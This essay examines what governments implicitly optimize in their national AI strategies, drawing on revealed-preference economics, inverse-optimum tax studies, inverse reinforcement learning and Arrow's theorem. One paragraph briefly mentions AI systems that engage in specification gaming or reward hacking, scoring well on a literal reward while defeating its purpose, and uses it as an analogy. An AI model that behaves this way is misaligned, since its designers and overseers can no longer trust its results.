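# What Governments Optimize For When They Write National AI Strategies

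## National AI strategies and the idea that they have an objective

A national AI strategy is an official document that sets out, for a whole country, what its government wants from artificial intelligence and how it plans to get it. Governments publish these documents under various titles, such as action plans, strategic programmes and policy frameworks. *How different countries view artificial intelligence*, an early comparison by the Washington think tank Brookings, drew on 34 plans that totalled more than 1,700 pages, or about fifty pages each.

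The number of countries with a national AI strategy depends on what counts as one. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies in 205 countries, including some that are not members of the United Nations, and found 95 by the end of 2025. They counted only documents that were strictly about AI and covered the entire country. This excluded digital strategies in which AI is one topic among several, and plans for a single sector or department, such as Canada's plan for its federal public service.

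Some governments with an AI policy therefore have no AI strategy in this sense. *Parallel Audit on AI* (EUROSAI, 2026), by the state audit offices of eleven European countries and Israel, found approved AI strategies in six of the twelve: Estonia, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Switzerland. Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia had put their AI aims into broader digital strategies, Israel was running a standalone initiative, Albania was still drafting a strategy, and Lithuania had a 2019 draft that its government never approved. A government with a strategy may also keep some of its aims in other documents. Faveri and Bhasin suspect that national security rarely appears among the goals they coded because many states deal with it in separate security strategies.

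### Who writes a strategy, and what goes into it

Governments usually assign the drafting to a ministry for information technology and communications, for the economy or finance, or for education, science and innovation, according to *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Ministries often consult outsiders before drafting, most commonly through expert groups and workshops.

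Practice varies a good deal around that pattern. In Finland the economy minister appointed a working group in May 2017 and asked it how the country could become a frontrunner in applying AI. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published the group's report, *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which proposes eight key actions to the government. China's plan came from the State Council, the country's cabinet. Canada chose a research institute, CIFAR, to lead its first strategy, and before its latest one it gathered more than 11,000 public submissions and advice from a 28-member task force. The choice of author probably affects a strategy's aims, since an economics ministry has reasons to write about competitiveness and a research institute has reasons to write about researchers.

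Faveri and Bhasin sort the contents of national AI strategies into goals (what the policy should accomplish), approaches (the means) and principles (the values to uphold). Of the eleven countries that answered EUROSAI's question about content, nine focused on skills and education and nine on getting firms and public bodies to use AI. Seven covered regulation and trust, seven research, and five infrastructure such as data and computing capacity.

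The fourth ingredient is money, which is often the hardest to find. Canada attached $125 million to its 2017 strategy. Elsewhere, AI spending tends to be included in larger budgets for digital services or research. Fewer than half of the countries in the EUROSAI audit reported a clearly defined AI budget, although the auditors regard funding as "a decisive test of seriousness".

Performance indicators have become more common in national AI strategies. Brookings found that the early plans mostly lacked metrics for judging performance and gave too little detail about who would carry out the measures and by when. Several years later, the European auditors found indicators in many strategies, such as the number of AI graduates, the rate at which small firms adopt the technology, and the number of public services that use it. These indicators often had numerical values attached, which makes a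 strategy look more like something that can be scored.

### From 2017 to the second editions

In March 2017, Canada released what *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) describes as the first fully funded national AI strategy. It was mainly a plan for research. Its goals, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Canada AI Strategy*, were more AI researchers and skilled graduates, closer collaboration among the country's AI institutes, intellectual leadership on the economic, ethical and legal implications of AI, and a national research community.

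China followed in July with a very different document. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) opens with the ambition "to build China's first-mover advantage". The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The State Council also wrote of national security, public services and social stability, but set no comparable figures for them. Finland's strategy, published in the autumn, was about applying AI rather than inventing it. The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* summarises its aims as more competitive business, better and more efficient public services, and a well-functioning society whose citizens live well.

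Eighteen countries had followed Canada by December 2018. Dutton's *An Overview of National AI Strategies* had said of the first wave that "no two strategies are alike". Faveri and Bhasin counted 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 in 2025, when another 30 had one in progress. New Zealand was the last OECD member to publish one, according to Parr, Laws, Williams and colleagues (2025) on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page. Growth now comes largely from elsewhere. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

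Countries that published AI strategies early have been writing second editions, which give more weight than the first to computing power, national control of data, safety and the supply of skilled people. Much of this is called AI sovereignty, which Stanford HAI defines as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about how AI is developed, used and governed on its territory. *Sovereign AI* (2025) attributes this shift to a worry that dependence on foreign providers for critical infrastructure harms the national interest. It gives the example of India, whose government has committed about US$1.14 billion to a mission that combines national computing infrastructure with AI tools for the country's many languages. In Europe and Central Asia the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

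Canada's stated objectives for AI changed noticeably twice in nine years, although its research institutes stayed largely the same. The first phase of the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* funded researchers and institutes. The second, from 2021, added $443.8 million and later $174 million, with the stated purpose of getting businesses to use AI. In June 2026 the government released *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled *AI for All*, which it organised around trust, opportunity and sovereignty.

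### Scoring a hospital

Asking what a government is maximizing means borrowing the concept of an objective function from economics and engineering. An objective function is a rule that scores outcomes, so that the best choice is the one with the highest score.

The hospital can afford ten more nurses, and its manager cares about two things: how quickly emergency patients see a doctor, and how well they recover. Neither is easy to observe directly, so the manager uses the percentage of patients who see a doctor within four hours and the percentage who go home and do not have to come back within a month. Each percentage is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an aim that is hard to measure. The score is the first percentage plus *w* times the second, where *w* is a weight that sets how much recovery counts relative to speed. If *w* is 2, one percentage point of recovery is worth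 two points of speed.

The ten nurses could go to the entrance or to the wards, with these results:

| Where the nurses go | Seen within four hours | Home without a return | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 95 | 80 | 175 | 255 |
| Wards | 85 | 88 | 173 | 261 |

The entrance plan scores higher with equal weights, and the wards plan scores higher when recovery counts double. The two plans tie when 95 + 80*w* = 85 + 88*w*, which gives *w* = 1.25. The nurses and patients are the same in the last two columns, so the difference in result comes only from the weight.

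A constraint is a limit that every choice must respect, even if breaking it would improve the score. Here the money for ten nurses is a constraint, and a legal minimum of staff on each ward could be another. A target is a value of an indicator that someone commits to reach, usually by a date, such as 95% of patients within four hours by the end of the year. A target changes incentives even when the proxy stays the same. A hospital at 94% has a strong reason to improve by one point, but the target gives a hospital at 96% no reason to improve further.

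Canada's 2026 strategy has the same parts. The government's aim is for Canadians to benefit from AI. Its main proxy is adoption, which it asserts "will drive AI's benefits for Canadians". Its target is to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The principles that appear in nearly every strategy, such as privacy and transparency, look like constraints but may not be. If a government gives up a principle whenever it gets in the way of its other aims, that principle is another aim with a small weight, not a constraint.

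### Stated and revealed objectives

Suppose now that the hospital's manager announces that recovery matters twice as much as speed, but then sends all ten nurses to the entrance. The manager's stated objective gives recovery a weight of 2. The decision makes sense only if that weight is below 1.25, which points to a different, revealed objective.

A government's stated objective is what it says it wants, and a national AI strategy is the obvious place to look for it. Its revealed objective is the one that would best explain what it does with money, law and authority. Targets lie somewhere in between. They are still words, but a government that misses a published number suffers some political damage, so its choice of which goals to quantify is informative. In *AI for All*, the Government of Canada describes trust as the strategy's "north star", but the list of promised outcomes has figures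 for adoption, jobs and GDP and none for trust.

That is only suggestive. Trust may be missing because it is hard to measure, or because the government sees it as a means to adoption, which is how the government argues. Choices can also mislead. If the hospital's wards had no room for more staff, we could not infer the weight from the manager's decision, because the building would have constrained it.

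Strategies also may not be plain statements of preference. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reviews work by the political scientists Bareis and Katzenbach, who treat strategies as performances, or narratives that help bring a particular version of AI into being. On that view, a government that writes of leading the world may be trying to attract investors or coordinate its own ministries. The review concludes that strategies are informative about ambitions, but that learning about implementation requires other evidence. Stanford HAI similarly warns that its own data on strategies reflect "policy intent rather than actual progress".

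A national AI strategy comes out of working groups, consultations and bargaining between ministries, so it may not express any single person's preferences. It can still be described as if it had an objective, because dividing a finite budget between supercomputers, teachers and safety research means trading one aim against another, even if nobody thinks of it that way. An objective function summarizes those trade-offs by giving each aim a weight. If a government's choices contradict one another badly enough, no single set of weights will fit them, and that would also be worth knowing.

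### Four candidates, and the problem of gaming

Four measures recur as candidates for the objective of national AI strategies. Economic growth, usually measured by GDP or the share of firms that use AI, is a proxy for prosperity. Citizen trust, which governments measure with surveys, is a proxy for AI that people have good reason to rely on. Strategic advantage is a country's position relative to its rivals, for example in computing power or leading companies, and is a proxy for security and freedom of action. Social welfare combines the wellbeing of all citizens into one score using a formula called the social welfare function. It comes closest to what the other three are meant to achieve, but is the hardest to calculate.

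Each can diverge from what it stands for. The imaginary hospital could reach its 95% target by starting the clock only when a patient leaves the waiting room, without anyone seeing a doctor sooner. Machine-learning researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for scoring well on the literal objective while defeating its purpose. The terms come from work on AI systems that learn by trying to increase a numerical reward and sometimes do so in ways their designers didn't want.

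Governments that attach numerical measures to their AI policies have created something a little like a reward, and they rely on ministries, agencies and firms to pursue it. What do national AI strategies implicitly maximize, and can the people accountable for the measures game them, as a machine can game its reward?

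## How an objective is inferred from a government's choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy, without any claim about what they think. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, an observer can infer that the shopper prefers the first. Economists call this revealed preference. It works only if the choices are consistent. An observer can't infer a preference from someone who buys tea when coffee is affordable and then coffee when tea is affordable. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that consistency is also enough. If a record of purchases contains no such contradiction, including indirect ones that run through several baskets, then the shopper could have been maximizing a single objective function, in which more is better, throughout.

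The same reasoning applies to a government that chooses between roads, taxes or research programmes. But inconsistency can only appear across several choices, so a single budget always fits some objective, and usually a great many. To narrow them down, a researcher needs either a long record of choices or strong assumptions about how the government chose that budget.

### Freeway routes and railway stations

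Daniel McFadden applied revealed preference to a government agency's choices in the mid-1960s. A graduate student, Phoebe Cottingham, had data on where California's highway department had routed its freeways and wanted to use it to study how institutions make decisions. McFadden built her a statistical model based on a theory of choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce. He traces the multinomial logit model to this work in *Daniel L. McFadden*, the autobiographical note he wrote when he won the Nobel Prize in 2000. Economists now use the model to study how people choose occupations, cars and means of travel.

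The model gives every candidate route a weighted score, like the one for the hospital's nurses. A simple version would be

*V* = −α × (cost) + β × (travel time saved) − γ × (homes demolished)

The probability that the agency picks a route is *e* to the power of that route's score, divided by the sum of *e* to the power of each candidate route's score. If there are two candidates and one scores a point higher, the agency has about a 73% chance of picking it. The choice isn't certain because the agency may weigh considerations that the researcher has no data on. The researcher then looks for the values of α, β and γ that make the agency's actual choices most likely.

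The ratio between two weights shows how much of one goal the agency would give up for another. In an invented example where α is 0.1 per million dollars and γ is 0.02 per home, the agency has behaved as if it would spend $200,000 to save a home, whether or not its engineers thought about it that way.

That "as if" comes from McFadden. *The revealed preferences of a government bureaucracy, theory* (1975) developed a way to find a decision rule that an organisation behaves as if it were following. He applied it to the California Division of Highways in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1976). He tested how the agency compared benefits with costs, which can change its choice of route. An agency that subtracts costs from benefits will prefer a route that costs 100 million and brings 180 million in benefits to one that costs 40 million and brings 90 million, while an agency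 that divides benefits by costs will prefer the cheaper route. He also tested how the agency implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced its routes.

Politics mattered a good deal in a later case, the Californian high-speed railway that 52.6% of the state's voters approved in 2008. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) modelled how much each of 7,866 census tracts stood to gain from the line, estimated how strongly those gains swayed votes, and compared the planned stations with other places where the planners could have put them. If moving a station would have raised total income but lost votes, and the planners left it where it was, they must have valued those votes at least as much as the extra income. Moves they declined that would have won votes but lowered income set an upper limit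 on how much they valued votes.

This gives a range for the weight on votes that excludes zero. For one more percentage point of support, the planners would have given up as much as 0.89% of aggregate income if they believed the 2008 cost projections, or 0.14% if they believed those of 2022. Planners indifferent to votes would have put stations nearer the big cities, where votes were harder to sway, and raised the line's projected gross benefits by 15 to 25%. The conclusion that votes counted is fairly secure, but the size of the weight varies about sixfold depending on how much the planners expected the railway to cost.

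### The weights in Dutch tax plans

The inverse-optimum method can infer an objective from a single policy. It assumes the policy is the best one available under some objective, then calculates the weights in that objective that would make this true. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro pioneered the method for tax systems, where the weights show how much a government values an extra euro for people at each income level.

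Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, were the first to apply the method to parties. An unusual Dutch practice made this possible. Before every national election since 1986, the major parties have voluntarily sent detailed policy proposals to the CPB, the government's economic research bureau, which calculates how each programme would affect public finances, employment and incomes. Jacobs and colleagues used the 2002 proposals of the Socialist Party, the Labour Party, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD.

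The weight a party gives an income group is the amount, in euros, by which social welfare rises in the party's view when someone in that group receives one more euro. This definition comes from *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016), an earlier version of the study. The average weight is about 1, so a weight of 1.3 means that the party cares more than average about that group.

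The calculation begins with marginal tax rates, the share of each extra euro earned that a person loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits. Using the CPB's tax calculator, Jacobs and colleagues simulated a 3% wage rise for each of 29,229 employees and recorded how much of it the person kept. They repeated this under each party's proposals.

Next they needed to know how people respond to taxes. They used the response built into the CPB's model, which amounts to an elasticity of about 0.25. This means people earn roughly 2.5% more when the share they keep of an extra euro goes up by 10%.

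The weights come from balancing the gains and losses of a small tax change. If a party raised the marginal rate slightly at an income of €30,000, everyone who earns more than that would pay a little more tax. The treasury would gain the money, and the party would count those taxpayers' loss according to the weight it gives them. People who earn around €30,000 would have less reason to earn more, so some revenue would be lost. If the party's plan is already the best by its own objective, the gain and the losses must cancel out, because otherwise the party would have changed the rate.

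The same balance must hold at €31,000. The only difference between the two cases is the people who earn between €30,000 and €31,000, so subtracting one balance from the other isolates their weight. If we leave out some small terms for income effects and for people who stop working altogether, the result is

*g*(*z*) = 1 + (1 / *f*(*z*)) × (rate at which *L*(*z*) changes with income)

Here *g*(*z*) is the weight of people with income *z*, and *f*(*z*) measures how many people have that income. *L*(*z*) is the revenue lost to weaker incentives at that income. It equals *e* × *T*′ / (1 − *T*′) × *z* × *f*(*z*), where *e* is the elasticity and *T*′ the marginal tax rate. The weight is above 1 where this loss rises with income and below 1 where it falls.

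For the very highest incomes the formula reduces to *g* = 1 − *a* × *e* × *T*′ / (1 − *T*′), where *a* measures how quickly the number of earners thins out towards the top. Jacobs and colleagues estimated *a* at 3.16 for the Netherlands. With an elasticity *e* of 0.25, a top marginal rate of 50% implies a weight of 0.21 for the rich, 56% implies about zero, and 60% implies −0.18. A negative weight means the rate is so high that lowering it would bring in more revenue, which the government could use to make everyone better off.

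As their reputations would suggest, all four parties gave the poor more weight than the rich, and the left-wing parties did so more strongly than the right-wing ones. But every party gave its highest weight to people in the middle. In the existing tax system, the weights rose with income up to about the 25th percentile and stayed level until about the 50th. The Socialist Party's plan would have raised the middle's weight further relative to that of the working poor, because it introduced a tax credit for low earners and withdrew it just above the minimum wage. The weight on the rich was close to zero, and slightly negative in the main estimate.

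All four parties also stayed close to the existing system. Jacobs and colleagues measured this by comparing the variance of the weights in each plan with that in the existing system. The variance changed by 2 to 3% under the Labour and VVD plans, by 5% under the Christian Democrats' and by 14% under the Socialists'. The researchers contrast this with the heated campaign rhetoric, in which parties promised that things would be very different once they won.

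Some of these findings depend more than others on the elasticities used. When Jacobs and colleagues raised or lowered the elasticities by 50%, the high weight on the middle remained, but the negative weight on the rich disappeared with the lower elasticities. In the formula above, halving the elasticity changes the weight implied by the same 56% top rate from zero to about one half.

It is also unclear what the weights represent. Jacobs and colleagues call them "political weights" because a party's plan reflects its strategy as well as its idea of a good society. A party has to consider that middle-income voters are numerous, that coalition partners must accept the plan, and that groups that benefit from the current system resist changes to it. A party may instead tax low earners lightly because it regards work as a source of dignity, and the method would then understate how much it cares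 about the poor. Politicians may also confuse marginal with average tax rates, in which case their plans are a poor guide to what they want.

### Why AI strategies are harder to read

The Dutch tax plans suit the inverse-optimum method unusually well. A tax plan covers every level of income, so it contains a decision for each one, all in euros. The CPB checks that the parties' sums add up, which stops them from promising everything at once. It also uses one set of estimates of how people respond to taxes, and there seems to be little disagreement among the parties about them. A researcher who knows what a party believes its policy will do can attribute the rest of the plan to what the party wants. The plans also feed into government policy, as 92% of the measures in the 2012–2017 coalition agreement had appeared in election programmes.

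National AI strategies have few of these features. Their aims, such as more researchers, safer systems and control over data, have no common unit, and there is often no clearly defined AI budget. No agency like the CPB estimates what another million euros would achieve if spent on computing power rather than teacher training, and strategies seldom list the rejected options. Each country also writes its strategy in its own circumstances, which makes strategies harder to compare than four Dutch parties that faced the same choices in the same year.

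Another method is to ask governments or parties directly how they would trade their aims against each other, but this too requires a lot of data. *The Measurement of Quadratic Preference Functions with Small Samples* (Merkies and Nijman, 1981) used a 1977 survey in which seven Dutch parties scored 16 economic programmes from 0 to 100. Each programme combined values for unemployment, inflation, competitiveness, labour's share of income and the public sector's share. A flexible objective function for five variables has 20 parameters besides its constant, too many to determine from 16 scores, so Merkies and Nijman had to simplify the function and also use each party's statement of its ideal programme. Some parties left programmes unscored, and some wrote comments like "revolution" instead of a score. The same difficulty would arise with AI strategies, which have more aims and vaguer ones.

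### Dividing a budget

A small example shows how much depends on what a government believes. Suppose that a state divides a budget *B* among several AI programmes. It spends *b*ᵢ on programme *i*, gives that programme's aim a weight *w*ᵢ, and believes that money spent on it has effectiveness *a*ᵢ. It chooses the amounts to maximize the sum of

*w*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ × ln(*b*ᵢ)

over all the programmes. The natural logarithm, ln, builds in diminishing returns: doubling a programme's budget always adds the same amount to the score, so each extra euro adds less than the one before.

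One more euro for programme *i* raises the score by *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ. If this figure were higher for one programme than for another, the state could do better by moving a euro between them. At the best division it must be the same everywhere, so spending is proportional to *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, and each programme receives

*b*ᵢ = *B* × *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / (sum of *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ over all programmes)

Now suppose that the state has €100 million and spends €80 million on computing power and €20 million on training workers. Then *w* × *a* must be four times as large for computing as for training. This is all that the budget can tell us. The weights depend on how the state rates the two programmes' effectiveness:

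| Believed effectiveness of computing relative to training | Weight on computing : weight on training |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4 : 1 |
| Four times as effective | 1 : 1 |
| Eight times as effective | 1 : 2 |

If the government believes that both programmes work equally well, the 80/20 split means that it cares more about the aim of the computing programme. If it believes that computing works eight times better, the same split means that it cares twice as much about the aim of the training programme, and spends less on it only because it expects little from the money.

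The inferred weights also depend on the assumed shape of the returns. If the score used the square root of spending instead of the logarithm, the same 80/20 split with equal effectiveness would imply weights of 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Constraints weaken the inference further. If an earlier contract obliges the state to spend at least €80 million on computing, the state might have preferred to spend less, so we can infer only that the ratio of *w* × *a* is at most 4. Fajgelbaum and colleagues found the same kind of upper limit for the railway planners.

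We can learn more from a change in the split. Suppose it moves from 80/20 to 60/40 the following year, so the ratio of *w* × *a* falls from 4 to 1.5. If the government's beliefs about effectiveness have stayed the same, the relative weight on computing has fallen by a factor of 2.7, whatever those beliefs are. Comparisons between two countries with the same beliefs work the same way, as do comparisons between the Dutch parties. But beliefs about what AI spending can achieve are among the things most likely to change between one strategy and the next, or to differ between a country that has large AI companies and one that has none.

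A strategy's text can help in inferring objectives, since governments often explain why they expect a measure to work. When Canada's government writes that adoption will drive the benefits of AI, the sentence reads like a goal but states a belief about what works. Using such statements means relying on the document for the government's beliefs but not for its aims, although a government that wants to justify a decision has reason to exaggerate both.

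### The same problem in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have studied a more general form of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward and a computer system learns behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of a person or machine and looks for the reward that the behaviour would maximize. Researchers hope that a machine could learn what people want by watching them, without anyone having to write it down. A related technique, inverse reward design, starts from the reward that a programmer wrote and treats it as evidence about what the programmer wanted.

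In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms for inferring a reward from observed behaviour, and pointed out that the problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero for everything fits any observed behaviour, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Many less trivial rewards usually fit as well. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by adding a preference, such as favouring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. That makes the problem solvable, but the researcher chooses the preference rather than inferring it from the data.

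In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the earlier assumption that the behaviour was optimal. They split the explanation of any behaviour into a reward and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into actions, including any mistakes. Different pairs of planner and reward can produce identical behaviour. The government with the 80/20 budget may plan competently and have weights of 4 to 1, or it may plan perfectly and want to spend exactly 80% on computing for its own sake. In principle, it could even always pick the worst option by its own standards, which would be the reverse of the competent government's.

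That last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. Some absurd pairs of objective and planning method are about as simple as any explanation that fits, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses them. More data doesn't help either, because the pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. An observer has to add assumptions about how the agent plans that can't be inferred from its behaviour.

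We know a good deal about how ministries work from laws, minutes, audits and interviews, and none of it suggests that they systematically choose what they like least. But a finance ministry could quite realistically take last year's budget and add 2% to everything. The inverse-optimum method would still produce precise weights from that budget, and they would describe a decision from years ago, or no decision at all. The closeness of the Dutch plans to the existing tax system could reflect shared values, political caution or this kind of inertia, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

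### Whether a state can have an objective

The discussion so far has treated the state as a single decision-maker. The political scientist Graham Allison criticised this assumption in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Analysts usually explain a government's action by asking what goal it would serve, as if one person had chosen it. Allison called this the rational actor model and proposed two others. In the organizational process model, a government's actions are the output of large organisations following their routines. In the governmental politics model, they result from bargaining between officials who want different things and have different amounts of power.

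One of Allison's examples shows how careless inference from behaviour can mislead. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, but then built the launch sites without camouflage, which allowed American spy planes to recognise them. An observer who assumes that a government acts as a single mind has to find a purpose for this, such as Soviet leaders wanting the Americans to see the missiles. Allison's organizational explanation is that the construction crews built the sites as they always had in the Soviet Union, where nobody had needed to hide them.

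Kenneth Arrow's work gives the objection a mathematical form. Suppose that three ministries have to choose one priority for an AI strategy, and rank the options as follows:

| Ministry | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Computing | Skills | Safety |
| Education | Skills | Safety | Computing |
| Interior | Safety | Computing | Skills |

Three ministries can each rank computing, skills and safety consistently and still, by two votes to one, prefer computing to skills, skills to safety, and safety to computing. If the cabinet votes first on computing against skills and then puts the winner against safety, safety wins. If it starts with skills against safety and then puts the winner against computing, computing wins. An observer who sees only the result would mistake an effect of the voting order for a government priority.

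Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three mild conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options using only how individuals rank those two, and it does not simply copy one person's ranking. A government could avoid this result if its members could compare how strongly they feel, or if their rankings happened to follow a compatible pattern. But a government is not guaranteed to have an objective in the way that a consistent individual does.

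McFadden's "as if" answers this objection because it does not require an agency's staff to agree. Bargaining can even produce exactly the budget that a single maximizer would choose. Suppose the economy ministry would split the AI budget 95/5 between computing and training, and the education ministry would split it 35/65. If the cabinet's compromise gives the economy ministry three quarters of the influence, computing receives 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 35 = 80% of the money. In the budget model with equal effectiveness, the state then behaves as if its weights were 4 to 1, although no minister holds those weights.

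The implied weights may be enough to describe a budget, but they are useful for predicting the next one only while the balance of power that produced them lasts. If a reshuffle gives the two ministries equal influence, the split becomes 65/35 and the implied weight on computing falls by more than half, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Whether a government behaves as if it had an objective is partly an empirical question, but only some methods can show that it does not. The inverse-optimum method has a separate weight for every income, so it can fit almost any smooth tax schedule, though sometimes with strange results such as the negative weights on the rich. McFadden's approach can fit badly because it uses a few weights to account for many decisions.

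*The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities* (Fridstrom and Elvik, 1997) used a version of McFadden's model to explain how Norway's regional road administration ranked competing projects within each county. Costs and benefits had a statistically detectable but marginal influence on the rankings, and costs mattered more than benefits. Given the same ratio of benefits to costs, the administration preferred smaller projects. The models explained a fairly small share of the priorities. The administration may have had aims that Fridstrom and Elvik had no data on, or it may have had no stable set of weights.

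Interviews can help tell these possibilities apart. In *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Nyborg (1996) asked members of the Norwegian parliament how they decided on national road investments. Most found cost-benefit analysis useful, but apparently not for ranking projects. They used the figures to pick out the proposals that needed political attention from a very long list, though for this they seem to have relied much more on information about local conflicts than on the figures. Modelling these politicians as choosing roads to get the highest total score would therefore misrepresent how they used the figures.

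## What strategies say, and what their targets and budgets show

The evidence for a government's AI objectives consists of what it writes, the numerical targets it promises to meet, and what it buys. More expensive choices are generally better evidence of what a government wants, but they are harder to find and harder to attribute to AI.

### What 74 strategies contain

Besides counting national AI strategies, Faveri and Bhasin analysed the text of 74 of them. They first read every document and drew up a codebook of recurring ideas, with narrower ideas grouped under broad ones. Supporting national AI research, for example, includes training more graduate students. They then read the documents again and copied each passage that contained one of these ideas into a spreadsheet next to its code. They gave each strategy a 1 for every idea it contained and a 0 for every idea it lacked.

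| Idea | Kind | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Four in five strategies include the goal of becoming an AI leader, though some aim for less than world leadership. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub.

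Ethical use appears in nearly every strategy, usually alongside privacy, transparency and trust. More specific commitments are much rarer. Respect for human dignity and the inclusion of diverse groups appear in fewer than 35 strategies, and public consultation and a focus on legislation in fewer than 30. Faveri and Bhasin see a risk of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without backing it with commitments. The counts are consistent with that, but some governments may have put their commitments elsewhere. EU members, for example, have little reason to propose an AI law in their strategies because the EU's AI Act already applies there.

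The method records only whether an idea appears, so one sentence on human rights counts as much as a chapter. For the imaginary hospital, it would show that the manager had mentioned both speed and recovery, but not the weight *w*. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies that were not in English, as well as those they could not obtain. They counted each updated edition separately, so a country that revises its strategy often has more influence on the totals.

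The low count for national security is probably the least reliable guide to what governments want, because many security aims appear in other documents. Faveri and Bhasin cite Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy of February 2026, which covers AI throughout but is not an AI strategy by their definition. Chatham House, a London think tank, points to Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025, which describes advanced AI as essential for next-generation defence.

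### One country, several documents

Scoring how much of a text is about each theme comes closer to measuring the theme's weight than coding it as 1 or 0. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the most recent strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They did not count keywords, so two governments can score alike while using different vocabulary. They then combined the themes into two broader measures. The first compares the language of ethics and regulation with the language of growth and innovation. The second measures how much of a text is about things the government wants to deliver, such as growth, public services and data infrastructure.

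Grouping countries with similar profiles produced four clusters:

| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Estonia, Singapore |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

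The four clusters that Antoine and Chalmers found in the texts of national AI strategies don't match the American model of innovation, European model of regulation and Chinese model of state-led development that commentators often describe. EU members appear in all four, and China shares a cluster with India and Japan.

This is good evidence of what the documents emphasize but much weaker evidence of policy. Germany and Saudi Arabia are in the same cluster, but few people would conclude that their governments give ethics the same weight in their decisions.

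The position of the United States also depends on which document one reads. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan, which covers a wide range of policy and places the country in the growth-oriented cluster. The government's March 2026 legislative recommendations are shorter and narrower, and would have placed it elsewhere. Antoine and Chalmers consider this part of their point, since governments write each text for a particular purpose and moment. But it means that the United States has no well-defined stated objective until someone chooses a text to represent it.

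The results also depend on the method. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated countries high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management and capacity development. They rated the United States high on all six and Canada low on all six. Governments score well on this kind of rating by covering many topics, while Antoine and Chalmers's first measure shows which way a text leans. Canada's short research plan of 2017 could therefore score low on the rating and still look balanced on their measure.

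### Signals and copies

Even a perfect measure of emphasis would leave open whether a government means what it writes. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* treats the contents of a strategy as signals and compares them with the claims of a used-car seller. A seller may call a car reliable but refuse to give a warranty, and the refusal is the more informative signal. Brookings classifies signals by whether the government sends them deliberately and whether they are true:

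| | True | Not true |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | Traditional signal: a plan gives the correct sum invested in AI research for healthcare | Opportunistic signal: a government writes about public services but intends to use AI for warfare |
| **Not deliberate** | Inadvertent disclosure: heavy planned spending on infrastructure reveals a belief that the country lacks it | Mixed signal: a government declares that it uses anonymised public data but fails to do so |

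Brookings compared the plans with other evidence about each country to decide which stated aims were true signals. It counted strengthening research and improving access to data as true signals, but not using AI in public services, because some countries that announced that aim lacked the conditions to support it. Brookings concludes that these governments probably had motives other than improving their citizens' lives.

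That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A government may sincerely want better public services and be badly prepared to provide them, and a strategy naturally includes plans for things that don't exist yet. A mismatch between a strategy's promises and the country's conditions shows that the promises will be hard to keep. To show that they were insincere, we would need to see the government pass up affordable chances to keep them.

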